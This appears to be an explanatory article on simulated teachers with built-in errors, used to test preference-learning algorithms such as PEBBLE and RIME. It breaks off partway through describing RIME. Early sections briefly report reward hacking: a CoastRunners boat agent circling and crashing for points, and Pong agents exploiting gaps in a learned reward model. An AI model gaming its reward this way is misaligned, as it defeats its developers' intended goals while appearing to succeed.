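# Simulated irrational teachers for testing preference-learning algorithms

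## Preference learning and the need for a simulated teacher

Preference learning is a way to train a computer system when nobody can write an adequate formula for what it should do. A person picks the better of two examples of the system's behaviour, such as two short clips of a simulated robot or two answers from a language model to the same request. After many comparisons, an algorithm infers a scoring rule that would explain the choices, and the system learns to score well by that rule. The source of the comparisons is called the teacher, or usually the annotator when the items are texts. Developers of these algorithms very often replace the person with a program, called a simulated teacher. The simplest simulated teacher never makes a mistake, but people do, so researchers have also written ones that err by design, for instance by making random mistakes or ignoring the start of a clip.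 Developers can use these irrational teachers to test whether an algorithm still works when the feedback it receives is poor.

In reinforcement learning, an agent, a program that acts in some environment, receives a numerical reward after each step and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to collect more. Somebody has to write the reward function, and a slightly wrong one can produce absurd behaviour. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, recall the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an agent collected the most reward by spinning in circles, on fire and crashing into other boats, instead of finishing the race. A spectator would have seen at once that this was bad racing. Preference learning addresses the difficulty by having a teacher compare behaviours, which requires only that kind of recognition.

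### The learning loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the procedure the form that later work on control tasks has largely kept:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the algorithm stores the resulting states and actions.
2. The algorithm cuts the record into segments, clips of one or two seconds in the 2017 experiments, and selects pairs of them. It usually favours pairs about which its own predictions are least certain.
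3. The teacher watches both segments and gives a preference label: the first is better, the second is better, they are equal, or the pair defies comparison and drops out.
4. The algorithm fits a reward model, normally a neural network, to all the labels so far.
5. The agent trains by ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise the output of the reward model. Its behaviour changes, and the new behaviour supplies new segments for step 2.

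Step 4 needs an assumption about how rewards turn into choices. Almost everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Write R(A) for the reward model's output summed over every step of segment A, and R(B) likewise for segment B. The model then sets

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / [exp R(A) + exp R(B)] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)])).

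The probability that the teacher prefers A is a logistic function of the difference in total reward. If the totals are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of one unit for A raises it to 73%, and a lead of three units to 95%. Elo ratings in chess similarly convert the gap between two players' ratings into a chance of winning.

Fitting means choosing the reward model that makes the recorded labels least surprising. The measure of surprise is the cross-entropy loss,

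loss = −Σ [ y(A) log P(A preferred to B) + y(B) log P(B preferred to A) ],

where the sum runs over all labelled pairs. If the teacher chose A, then y(A) is 1 and y(B) is 0; for a tie both are 0.5. Suppose the reward model gives A a 73% chance. If the teacher picks A, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss, and if the teacher picks B it adds 1.31. Had the model been 95% sure of A, a vote for B would have added 3.05. So a confident wrong prediction costs a great deal, and a single mistaken label can pull hard on a reward model that was right. A tie pulls the two totals towards each other.

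The formula depends only on differences in reward, so adding a constant to the reward of every step has no effect if the two segments have the same length. This is one reason Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards before training the agent on them. With language models, R(A) is a score for a whole answer. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, apply the same formula to the language model's own probabilities, without a separate reward model.

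The process returns from step 5 to step 2 because the agent needs new labels as it learns. When Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the task, and the agent exploited what it missed. In the game Pong, some agents learned not to lose points but never learned to score, and kept up the same volley indefinitely. Two algorithms also soon lead their agents into different behaviour and so need labels on different segments, which means a developer who changes the algorithm cannot simply reuse earlier labels.

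### What human judgments cost

A human teacher is affordable for a single run. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and each experiment required between half an hour and five hours of their time. The team estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the same run's computing.

Testing an algorithm takes many runs, though, and human feedback quickly becomes expensive. For *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator for language-model training, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers a median of $21 an hour. Labelling one training set of 10,000 instructions cost about $3,000. Several methods could share those labels, but each finished model needed its own human evaluation, which cost $242. Choosing among twenty variants of a method would therefore add $4,840. In control tasks, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues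 (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, recruited 2,033 people who gave 138 judgments each on average. The study thus used roughly 280,000 judgments to test one algorithm on three tasks, although fifty people judged each pair, far more than ordinary training would need.

More recent prices vary widely. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a human preference sample costs $1.30 to $1.55, against one or two cents for a synthetic one. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) puts a human-annotated pair at only $0.10 to $0.70. But that team produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, so even at the lower price, time may limit a developer more than money does.

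Even a modest benchmark can require millions of labels. Suppose a developer wants to compare two algorithms under six kinds of teacher on four tasks, with ten runs of each combination because chance affects every run. This requires 2 × 6 × 4 × 10 = 480 runs, or 120 per task. Suppose also that two are walking tasks with 1,000 labels per run and two are robot-arm tasks with 10,000. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark built on simulated teachers, also used these budgets. The total is 120 × (1,000 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 10,000) = 2,640,000 labels. At four seconds each, they would take one person about 2,930 hours, close to a year and a half of full-time work, and cost about $62,000 at AlpacaFarm's median wage. Changing one of the algorithms and testing it again would take another 1,320,000 labels. These figures exclude the trial runs in which developers tune an algorithm's settings.

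Even with enough money, a developer could not hire people to serve as the six kinds of teacher. Testing how an algorithm performs with a teacher who errs in exactly one answer out of ten requires a teacher who does so in every run. People have an unknown mixture of faults and do not keep to a timetable. One of Christiano and colleagues' learning curves, for example, is irregular because a contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule. A program can repeat the same fault at the same rate and answer immediately.

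### A reward to grade against

Simulation would be useful even if human labels were free. To measure exactly how well an agent has learned from a person's comparisons, a developer needs the scoring rule that the person had in mind, which nobody can observe directly. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from about 900 comparisons. They demonstrated success with a video, which is good evidence that the method works but would not help much in deciding whether a new version of the algorithm is four per cent better than the old one.

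To test a preference-learning algorithm, experimenters start from a task that already has a scoring rule, called the ground-truth reward. They hide this reward from the algorithm, let the simulated teacher consult it when labelling comparisons, and use it to grade the learned policy. The grade can be expressed as a normalised return, which is the ground-truth reward that the preference-trained policy earns divided by the amount earned by a policy trained directly on that reward. A value of 0.8 means that the preference-trained policy earned 80% as much as the directly trained one.

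Researchers often use the task's scoring rule to grade human-taught policies as well, but those scores are harder to interpret. Christiano and colleagues found that human labels produced a clearly better score than error-free simulated ones on a four-legged robot called Ant, apparently because they had told the contractors to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The contractors were following a slightly different rule from the scoring rule, which happened to help on this task but could lower the score on others. A low score could then mean either that the algorithm learned badly or that it learned well from somebody who wanted something else. With a simulated teacher, the experimenter knows which goal the labels are based on.

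Texts have no built-in scoring rule, so researchers have to supply a substitute. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) uses a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large language model from Google, and trained on real human feedback. The reward model scores two answers, and the simulated choice between them is drawn at random with the Bradley–Terry probability. The language models being trained are much smaller, in the hope that the reward model's judgments will be as hard for them to capture as a person's. Grades from such a set-up are exact only relative to the reward model, and any flaw in that model becomes part of the standard used for grading.

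### The oracle teacher and what it leaves out

The simplest simulated teacher is the oracle, which adds up the ground-truth reward over each segment and always prefers the segment with the higher total. Christiano and colleagues used one alongside their human contractors, and Metcalf and colleagues describe it as the most common labeller in research on preference-based reinforcement learning. It is easy to program and is a sensible first test of whether the algorithm can learn the task at all when the feedback is flawless.

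People do not label clips as consistently as an oracle that compares total rewards. They sometimes press the wrong key or misread a clip even when the better option is obvious. The Bradley–Terry model does not cover such slips, since its error rate falls towards zero as the reward gap widens, so Christiano and colleagues added to their reward model a 10% chance that the human answers at random. People also call two clips equal when they are only close. The oracle declares a tie only if the two totals match exactly, which happens fairly often in Atari games, where neither clip may contain a scoring event, and practically never in a walking task with continuous rewards. In Metcalf and colleagues' first round of labelling, the oracle gave no ties while the crowd gave many. The oracle also labels every pair, even two clips of a robot twitching on the floor, whereas their participants could answer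 "cannot tell". In some rounds the majority did so on as many as 27 of 200 pairs.

People also have limited attention, so they may judge a clip mainly by how it ended, whereas the oracle weighs every step equally. Finally, human judgments can be biased. The crowdworkers Dubois and colleagues hired tended to prefer longer answers, and collecting more labels does not average out this kind of bias as it eventually does random errors. Testing an algorithm only with the oracle cannot show whether it would fail under any of these conditions.

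Flawless labels carry less information than noisy ones in one respect. If a teacher follows the Bradley–Terry model, choosing A over B in 73 of 100 showings implies a reward gap of about one unit. The oracle chooses A all 100 times whether the gap is one unit or a thousandth of one, so its answers give only the order of the segments, not the size of the gap. The oracle's results are therefore not a safe upper limit on what an algorithm could achieve with people.

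### When is a simulation good enough?

A more realistic teacher needs some standard of realism, and the literature uses at least three, which do not always go together.

Label agreement is the share of comparisons on which the simulated and human teachers give the same answer. It is easy to measure because it requires labels but no training. Its natural ceiling is well below 100% because people disagree with one another. In AlpacaFarm, a held-out human matched the majority of three others 66% of the time, and the simulated annotators did so 65% of the time.

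To test for equal performance, the experimenter trains the same algorithm once on simulated labels and once on human labels, then scores both policies. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports such a comparison for its own method, with average scores of 78.6 from a scripted teacher and 75.5 from human teachers. The averages are close, but on one walking dataset the score was 108.1 with the scripted teacher and 90.8 with human teachers.

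Ranking agreement means that several algorithms rank in the same order with simulated teachers as with people. Dubois and colleagues made this their criterion of success for AlpacaFarm.

A simulated teacher that passes one test may fail another. Metcalf and colleagues found that policies could perform alike without high label agreement. In AlpacaFarm, a single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people about as well as people agree with each other, but it gave a misleading picture of which training methods were best. A simulation can also achieve ranking agreement without equal performance, or nearly equal performance without ranking agreement. Suppose algorithms X and Y score 80 and 70 with simulated teachers but 60 and 50 with people. The simulation overstates both scores by twenty points but ranks the algorithms correctly. If they instead score 71 and 70 in simulation but 70 and 71 with people, each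 simulated score is within a point of the true one, but the ranking is wrong.

The first of these simulations is more useful to someone developing algorithms. The developer has to decide which version to keep and will normally retrain it on human labels before anyone relies on it, so an error that affects all versions equally does no harm. A company that plans to release the model it trained on synthetic labels, however, has to care about the absolute result.

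Of the three, ranking agreement takes the most work to check, because at least two algorithms must each be trained with both kinds of teacher. Human trials in the field tend to be much smaller. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) compared its method with an older algorithm using feedback from five volunteers, who answered 400 queries on a single window-opening task. A review of the literature from 2012 to 2024, cited in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), found that fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested with human participants other than their own authors.

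Research on search engines, which uses simulated users in place of real ones, has measured both how realistic the simulators are and how well their rankings of search systems agree with reference rankings. In *SimEval-IR* (2026), simulators that clicked more like real users also tended to rank search systems more reliably, but the correlation was only about 0.4 in magnitude across two collections combined (it reached 0.75 on one of them). *AutoSim* (2026) ranked fourteen search systems with a simulated user and compared the order with that of official assessors. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.65, which means the two orders agreed on about 75 of the 91 possible pairs of systems if there were no ties. They agreed where systems differed clearly in quality. Simulated rankings deserve the least trust when the differences are small, as they often are between the versions that developers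 of learning algorithms must choose from.

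## A teacher with adjustable errors

An experimenter can build a teacher with known faults by adding them to the oracle. Lee and colleagues did this for B-Pref with a short program, SimTeacher, which looks up the ground-truth reward of two segments and returns a preference label. Five numbers control its answers: the rationality constant β, a discount factor γ, a mistake probability ε, a threshold for skipping a pair and a threshold for calling a tie. SimTeacher is an oracle at one setting of these numbers, and any other setting makes it depart from the oracle in a way the experimenter can state exactly.

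A small example illustrates all five settings. Segment A earns rewards of 3, 1 and 0 over three steps, and segment B earns 0, 1 and 2. In a walking task, A might show a robot taking a long stride and then stalling, and B might show one starting from a standstill and picking up speed. The totals are 4 and 3, so the oracle always picks A.

### How SimTeacher produces a label

SimTeacher goes through the following steps in order and stops as soon as it has an answer:

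1. It adds up the ground-truth reward over each segment. If even the larger total falls below the skip threshold, it discards the pair, as a person might who sees nothing worth rewarding in either clip.
2. If the two totals differ by less than the tie threshold, it labels the segments equal.
3. Otherwise it draws a choice at random, and the better segment has the higher chance.
4. With probability ε it reverses that choice, as if a person had pressed the wrong key.

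The chance in step 3 comes from a discounted total. For a segment of H steps with rewards r(1) to r(H), this is

D = γ^(H−1) · r(1) + γ^(H−2) · r(2) + … + γ · r(H−1) + r(H),

and the probability of choosing A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[D(A) − D(B)])).

With β = 1 and γ = 1, SimTeacher follows the ordinary Bradley–Terry model applied to the ground-truth reward. A's reward is one unit higher than B's, so SimTeacher chooses A 73% of the time. This probability approaches 100% as β increases and is 50% when β = 0.

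With a mistake probability of ε = 0.1, SimTeacher can end up with A in two ways. It can draw A and keep it, which has probability 0.731 × 0.9 = 0.658, or draw B and reverse it, which has probability 0.269 × 0.1 = 0.027. The total probability of A is therefore 0.685.

The discount factor γ represents myopia, the tendency to judge a segment mainly by how it ended. When γ is below 1, the last step gets full weight and each earlier step gets less weight than the one after it. At γ = 0.9 the three weights are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so A is worth 3.33 and B 2.9, and a teacher with infinite β still picks A. The middle step adds the same amount to both segments, so the teacher picks A only when 3γ² exceeds 2, which requires γ to be above √(2/3), or about 0.82. Below that value the teacher always picks B.

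The skip and tie tests use undiscounted totals, so combining a discount with a threshold can produce odd answers. Suppose B's last reward were 3 instead of 2, so that both segments totalled 4. Any positive tie threshold would make SimTeacher label them equal, even at γ = 0.5, where the discounted totals are 1.25 for A and 3.5 for B. With the original rewards and γ near 0.82, the discounted totals are equal, but a teacher with a tie threshold of 0.5 would not label the segments a tie because their undiscounted totals differ by 1. None of the standard teachers in B-Pref combines the two settings. A teacher that does should probably use discounted rewards in all the tests.

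Another simplification is that mistakes affect only choices. They never cause SimTeacher to declare a tie or skip a pair.

### The six standard teachers

Lee and colleagues defined six teachers, each with at most one change from the oracle. The last column of the table gives the label for segments A and B.

| Teacher | β | γ | ε | Threshold | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | infinite | 1 | 0 | none | always A |
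| Stoc (stochastic) | 1 | 1 | 0 | none | A 73% of the time |
| Mistake | infinite | 1 | 0.1 | none | A 90% of the time |
| Skip | infinite | 1 | 0 | skip threshold above zero | A, or no label once the threshold exceeds 4 |
| Equal | infinite | 1 | 0 | tie threshold above zero | A, or a tie once the threshold exceeds 1 |
| Myopic | infinite | 0.9 | 0 | none | always A |

Some details can confuse a reader who tries to reproduce these teachers. In the published code, Lee and colleagues write infinite β as −1 and call the Stoc teacher "Noisy". The paper's appendix lists ε = 0 for Mistake, which would make it identical to Oracle. This must be a misprint, since the main text and the code both have 0.1.

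Setting both thresholds to zero also has side effects. No difference can be smaller than zero, so Oracle never declares a tie, unlike the simulated teacher that Christiano and colleagues used. When the totals match exactly, the paper's formula for the error-free teacher picks the second segment. In the pseudo-code, a skip threshold of zero still discards a pair if both totals are negative. This makes no difference on a task whose rewards are never negative, but anyone who reused the pseudo-code for a task with penalties could lose comparisons between bad segments.

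### Thresholds that follow the agent

A single threshold in reward units would not work on every task, because one task may pay out thousands of points where another pays out ten. Lee and colleagues therefore tied both thresholds to the agent's current performance:

threshold = 0.1 × (H / T) × average return,

where H is the length of a segment, T is the length of an episode (one complete attempt at the task) and the average return is the total reward that the current policy earns per episode. Multiplying the return by H/T gives the amount that the agent earns, on average, over a stretch as long as one segment. The threshold is a tenth of that amount.

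Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps and a segment lasts 50. An agent with an average return of 200 earns about 10 per segment, so the threshold is 1. Once its average return rises to 900, it earns about 45 per segment and the threshold is 4.5.

The answer for A and B can therefore change during training. While the agent earns an average of 4 per three-step stretch, the threshold is 0.4 and both Skip and Equal choose A. Once the average passes 10, the threshold exceeds the one-unit difference between the segments, and Equal calls a tie. Skip discards the pair once the average passes 40, because even A then earns less than a tenth of that average.

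This reasonably models a person whose standards rise as the robot improves, but it also makes the teacher depend partly on the algorithm under test. If one algorithm learns faster than another, its Equal teacher will ignore larger differences in reward at the same point in training. The formula also assumes positive returns, because a negative average would make the tie threshold negative and no pair could count as equal.

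### β depends on the scale of the reward

A value of β can be interpreted only if the units of the reward are known, because the formula in step 3 always multiplies β by a difference in reward. Multiplying every reward in the example by ten makes the totals 40 and 30. The robot's behaviour and β are unchanged, but the chance of choosing A rises from 73% to 99.995%, so the teacher would pick B about once in 22,000 comparisons. Dividing the original rewards by ten instead lowers the chance to 52.5%, barely better than guessing.

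The same ambiguity arises wherever researchers try to infer goals from imperfect choices. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) studies players in competitive games whose choices depend only on the ratio of value to "temperature", which plays the role of 1/β. Scaling both by the same factor leaves the behaviour unchanged, so no amount of observation can separate them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β from preference labels likewise requires a calibration reward, a case in which the teacher's reward function is already known.

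Assuming the wrong β is mostly harmless for an algorithm that learns from a single teacher. If the algorithm assumes β = 1 and the teacher actually has β = 2, the algorithm will tend to learn rewards twice as large, but doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. A wrong β can matter more when an algorithm combines several kinds of feedback. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found overestimates of β particularly harmful in that situation.

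Reward scale matters a great deal in a benchmark. Lee and colleagues scaled the skip and tie thresholds because rewards differ in size between tasks, but they kept β = 1 for Stoc on every task. Segment length also affects the teacher's choices, since differences in reward can build up over more steps in a longer segment. The B-Pref experiments used 50-step segments for walking and 25-step segments for the robot arm.

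In a task with rewards between 0 and 1 per step, two 50-step segments that average 0.50 and 0.52 differ by one unit in total, so Stoc picks the better one 73% of the time. If the averages are 0.50 and 0.60, the difference is five units and Stoc is right 99.3% of the time. If the task's designer had scaled the rewards to run from 0 to 10 instead, even the first pair would differ by ten units, and Stoc would almost never err.

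An algorithm might thus do badly with Stoc on one task and well on another only because the tasks' rewards are on different scales. It would be fairer to compare tasks by the share of Stoc's labels that contradict the oracle than by β. Even this share can change during a run. An untrained agent earns little reward in any segment, so the differences between segments are small and Stoc is close to guessing. Later segments may differ by much more.

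### Random flips shrink a preference

The effect of the mistakes in step 4 has a simple general form. Let p be the probability that SimTeacher draws A in step 3, and let q be the probability that the final label favours A. As in the example,

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

Expanding the right-hand side gives q = p + ε − 2εp. Subtracting ½ from both sides and factoring gives

q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

p − ½ measures how far the teacher's preference is from a coin toss. Random flips multiply this distance by 1 − 2ε. With ε = 0.1 the multiplier is 0.8, so the distance in the example shrinks from 23.1 percentage points to 18.5.

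As long as ε is below ½, the multiplier is positive, so a segment that the teacher chose more than half the time before the flips is still chosen more than half the time afterwards. At ε = ½ the labels carry no information. Above ½ the teacher's less frequent choice becomes the more frequent one, though anyone who knew this could reverse the labels.

In Christiano and colleagues' reward model, the human has a 10% chance of answering at random. This is equivalent to an error rate of ε = 0.05, because a random answer matches the intended one half the time.

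A discount changes p itself and can move it across 50%. At γ = 0.5, the discounted totals are 1.25 for A and 2.5 for B, and a teacher with β = 1 chooses A only 22% of the time. Collecting more labels from this teacher would increase the probability an algorithm assigns to B being the better segment. Adding random flips would only move the 22% towards 50%, to about 28%.

Correcting systematic bias therefore requires something other than more labels, such as a model of the teacher that includes the same bias. Christiano and colleagues noted that their formula assumes a person doesn't care when things happen within a clip, and that it would be reasonable to add a discount or infer one from the person's answers.

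### What the flip formula leaves out

The formula for q gives the proportion of labels that would favour A if SimTeacher labelled the same pair many times. In the example, with β = 1 and ε = 0.1, a single label has a 31.5% chance of favouring the worse segment. A majority vote among an odd number of labels needs 11 labels to be right at least 95% of the time without flips, and 19 with them. When the two segments are close in value, flips multiply the number of labels required by roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is about 1.6 for ε = 0.1, 6 for 0.3 and 25 for 0.4.

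Algorithms for control tasks normally query the teacher about each pair once, rather than nineteen times, and rely on the reward model to combine information from similar segments. With only a few hundred labels, there may be little information to combine, and a neural network can fit the wrong labels along with the right ones.

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) measured how much extra labels help RIME, a learning algorithm that tries to detect and remove wrong labels, when SimTeacher makes random mistakes. On a two-legged walking task with 500 labels, RIME's average return was 909 at ε = 0.1 and 493 at ε = 0.3. Doubling the number of labels at ε = 0.3 raised the return to 741, recovering about 60% of the loss. These figures depend on how well RIME filters its labels as well as on the noise, but they fit the expectation that more labels can offset random errors.

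Flipped labels also no longer follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. For example, if a segment C has a total of 2, again with β = 1, γ = 1 and ε = 0.1, SimTeacher prefers A to B 68.5% of the time and B to C equally often. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each of these figures corresponds to a reward gap of 0.78, so the gap between A and C should be 1.55 and the teacher should prefer A to C 82.5% of the time. SimTeacher prefers A to C only 80.5% of the time.

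The mismatch grows with the difference between the segments. However bad a segment is, it still wins at least 10% of its comparisons, whereas the Bradley–Terry model predicts an upset only once in 22,000 comparisons at a gap of ten units. No assignment of rewards can reproduce all these frequencies. An algorithm that assumes the Bradley–Terry model can only approximate them, usually by underestimating the large gaps to make upsets more probable. The learned reward model may therefore be wrong even if the teacher's long-run answers put every pair in the correct order. Building the flips into the learning formula, as Christiano and colleagues did with their random answers, removes this mismatch, but the algorithm then needs a good estimate of ε.

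### Errors that depend on the clips

Mistakes at a constant rate are a special case. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, replace ε with a function N that can take a different value for each pair of segments. The derivation above still holds for each pair separately:

q − ½ = (1 − 2N)(p − ½).

Several of B-Pref's teachers fit this description if N is how often each teacher contradicts the oracle. For Mistake, N is 0.1 on every pair. For Stoc, N is 0.27 in the example and approaches 0.5 as the totals get closer, but it never passes 0.5, so Stoc's errors never reverse a preference in the long run. For Myopic, N is 0 on pairs where it always agrees with the oracle and 1 on pairs where it always contradicts it.

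Li and colleagues call all their error functions noise, but some behave like bias. One flips every label among the pairs that the current reward model rates as closest, and no others. Asking for those labels again under the same reward model would produce the same wrong answers.

Another version makes errors more likely when the clips are similar. The example formula is N = min(1, 1/d²), where N is the probability of an error and d is the distance between the two clips, so the teacher is always wrong when d is 1 or less. A person who couldn't tell two clips apart would probably guess, giving an N near ½, because reliably picking the worse clip requires telling them apart. Capping N at ½ would better model a teacher who has trouble distinguishing similar clips.

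The type of error affects which algorithms perform well. In Li and colleagues' experiments, errors tied to features of the clips sometimes hurt RIME far more than uniform flips did, and an algorithm with no filter outperformed RIME in most settings. On the two-legged walking task, however, RIME performed better with errors tied to large differences in joint force than with uniform ones.

### Where the default values come from

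Lee and colleagues motivate each type of error with an everyday observation about people, but they give no human data to support the values they chose, which are β = 1, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and thresholds at 10% of the average.

The mistake rate has the most support from other work. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reports that human annotators mislabelled 5% to 10% of comparisons in its experiments, so ε = 0.1 is at the upper end of that range. Simulated errors at those rates had little effect on most of the games but did serious harm in one, Montezuma's Revenge. Christiano and colleagues assumed, but did not measure, a rate equivalent to 5%, which is at the lower end.

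Cheng and colleagues found a much higher figure with less experienced people. They asked five students with no knowledge of robotics to compare clips of a one-legged robot learning to do backflips, and nearly 40% of the labels disagreed with experts' hand-written reward function. This is not equivalent to ε = 0.4, because some disagreements may concern clips of almost equal quality, and the students may have had a different idea of a good backflip. RIME learned consecutive backflips from 100 of these labels, which would be surprising if two in five had been random errors about clear-cut cases.

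The discount is harder to defend, because the effect of γ = 0.9 depends on the length of the segment. Over three steps it is mild. Over 50 steps, the length used for walking tasks, the first step counts only 0.6% as much as the last, and the final ten steps account for 65% of the total weight. If the example's rewards fall at the first, middle and last steps of a 50-step segment, with zeros in between, the standard Myopic teacher chooses B by a wide margin. The teacher would prefer A only if γ were above 0.992. In the 25-step segments used for robot-arm tasks, the first step counts 8% as much as the last, so the same teacher is noticeably less myopic there.

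Neither paper measures how much weight human teachers gave to different parts of a clip, so neither shows whether people neglect the opening to this extent. Christiano and colleagues' clips lasted one or two seconds, which is not long to remember.

### One error at a time

B-Pref changes one property of the oracle per test, so if an algorithm does worse with Mistake than with Oracle, Mistake's random flips must be the cause. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps none of these teachers matches a real person, and note that SimTeacher can easily combine several errors.

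Combined errors can interact, though. In the example, the Myopic teacher always chooses A, whether γ is 0.9 or 1. For a teacher with β = 1, the same discount lowers the chance of choosing A from 73% to 61%, because it narrows the gap from 1 to 0.43 and a narrower gap produces more random errors. Adding mistakes at ε = 0.1 lowers the chance to 58%. An error that is harmless alone can make another one worse, and testing each error separately will not reveal this.

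Testing every on-off combination of the five settings would be laborious but feasible, since it would take 32 teachers instead of six and about five times as many training runs. Choosing how much of each error to include is harder, because a mixture of five invented values is not necessarily closer to a person than one invented value. Cheng and colleagues consider good performance across several simulated teachers a hopeful sign for performance with people, but they also call for noise models that are closer to the errors people make.

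## Testing learning algorithms against imperfect teachers

An experimenter can hold the teacher's errors constant, change the algorithm, and see whether it performs better. Lee and colleagues did this in B-Pref with four tasks. In two, from the DeepMind Control Suite, a simulated body with two legs (Walker) or four legs (Quadruped) has to walk. In the other two, from Meta-world, a robot arm has to press a button or sweep a ball into a hole. In all four, the agent receives measurements of its own body and surroundings instead of camera images, and the ground-truth reward gives some credit at every step. These choices keep difficulties with vision and exploration from obscuring the effect of the labels.

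Every run has a fixed label budget. PEBBLE, the stronger of the two algorithms in the benchmark, received 500, 1,000 or 2,000 labels on walking tasks and 10,000 or 20,000 on arm tasks. It requests them in batches, for example 100 labels after every 20,000 steps on Walker. Lee and colleagues score walking tasks by normalised return and arm tasks by success rate. They then report the interquartile mean of ten runs, which is the average after discarding the best and worst quarters.

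The interquartile mean keeps a single outlier run from deciding a comparison, but it can also hide occasional failures. If eight runs score 0.9 and two collapse to 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.74, but the interquartile mean is 0.9, the same as if all ten had scored 0.9. Lee and colleagues also report the ordinary mean and the median in an appendix, and these are also worth checking for anyone interested in robustness.

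### PEBBLE and PrefPPO

PrefPPO is Christiano and colleagues' method with a newer reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO, which learns only from recent experience. PEBBLE, which three of B-Pref's four authors also published in 2021, differs from the original method in three ways:

- Before it requests any labels, the agent practises moving in varied ways. It earns a bonus, log‖s − s′‖, where s is its current state and s′ is the k-th most similar state it has visited, so unfamiliar states pay more.
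- It then learns with SAC, an algorithm that stores old experience and reuses it.
- Whenever the reward model changes, PEBBLE recalculates the rewards of all stored experience, because the old ones came from an outdated model.

Lee and colleagues gave PrefPPO the same exploratory practice and the same method of choosing queries as PEBBLE, so the two algorithms differ mainly in how they use experience. PEBBLE did better in most settings, with large gains on the arm tasks.

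Both algorithms learned fairly well from the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc, the two whose errors are random. Lee and colleagues published these results as graphs, and Cheng and colleagues later gave figures for PEBBLE over five runs. When a teacher with 10% mistakes replaced the oracle, PEBBLE's average return fell from 620 to 292 on Quadruped and from 877 to 749 on Walker, and its success rate on the button task fell from 100% to 93%. Later papers often cite B-Pref for the claim that 10% wrong labels badly damage learning. That is true of Quadruped, but the damage was much smaller on the other two tasks.

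### Ties and skipped pairs can help

On Quadruped, Lee and colleagues found that the Equal and Skip teachers were more useful than the oracle. In Cheng and colleagues' runs, PEBBLE averaged 743 with Equal, 776 with Skip and 620 with the oracle.

A likely reason is that the oracle picks a winner even when two attempts have almost equal totals, which trains the reward model to exaggerate a small difference. Labeling the pair a tie avoids this, and Skip avoids training the reward model to rank two poor attempts.

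The advantage is not certain, though. The oracle's average of 620 has a standard deviation of 194 over five runs, so its standard error is about 87, and the gap between it and Skip is less than two standard errors. MRN, another algorithm in the same comparison, did slightly better with the oracle (683) than with Equal (667) or Skip (653). B-Pref's ten runs make it more likely that the effect is real for PEBBLE, but ties and skips may not help every algorithm.

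### Which pairs to ask about

Lee and colleagues also used Quadruped to compare ways of choosing queries. The simplest is to draw pairs at random. Uncertainty sampling draws a larger set of pairs and keeps those for which several reward models' predictions differ most, or for which one model's prediction is closest to 50/50. Coverage sampling selects pairs that are unlike one another.

Uncertainty sampling gave the highest returns. Coverage sampling was no better than random choice and took longer to compute. With the Equal teacher, uncertainty sampling received more ties than the other methods and still produced better policies, which again suggests that ties are useful. Lee and colleagues also varied the timing of the queries, asking for twice or half as many labels at the start while keeping the total the same, but neither schedule gave a large gain over equal batches.

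### Why softening the labels did little

Label smoothing is a simple defence against wrong labels that treats each label as slightly uncertain. Lee and colleagues replaced the label y with 0.9y + 0.05, so that a vote for A counts as 95% for A and 5% for B. On Walker, with 500 labels from the Mistake teacher, this helped only slightly. Cheng and colleagues tried it on four tasks with 30% of labels wrong. Returns fell slightly on both walking tasks. The success rate rose from 22% to 28% on the button task but fell from 9% to 4% on a hammering task.

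The effect is small because smoothing barely reduces a wrong label's influence on the predicted reward gap. Suppose a pair is labelled wrongly, but the reward model ranks it correctly and gives the labelled choice a probability P of only 0.001. The slope of the loss with respect to the reward gap is then 1 − P = 0.999 without smoothing and 0.95 − P = 0.949 with it.

Christiano and colleagues applied their allowance for random answers to the reward model's prediction instead of the label. The loss is then −log(0.9P + 0.05), and the pull becomes

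0.9P(1 − P) / (0.9P + 0.05),

which is 0.018 in the example. A label that contradicts a confident prediction hardly moves the reward model at all. The mean absolute error, another loss that Cheng and colleagues tested, also has a pull that vanishes as P approaches zero. It raised the success rate on the button task from 22% to 71%, though its gain on Walker was small. The disadvantage is that a correct label also has little effect once the reward model is confidently wrong.

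### RIME: a filter for wrong labels

RIME, Cheng and colleagues' algorithm, goes further and decides which labels to use. It is built on PEBBLE and measures how surprising each label is with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a definite choice equals −ln P. This is the same as the label's cross-entropy loss. RIME works as follows:

1. During the exploratory practice, before any labels arrive, it trains the reward model to predict the exploration bonus. PEBBLE leaves the reward model at random values until the first labels.
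2. After each batch of queries, it calculates the surprise of every label collected so far.
3. It keeps the labels whose surprise is below a lower threshold.
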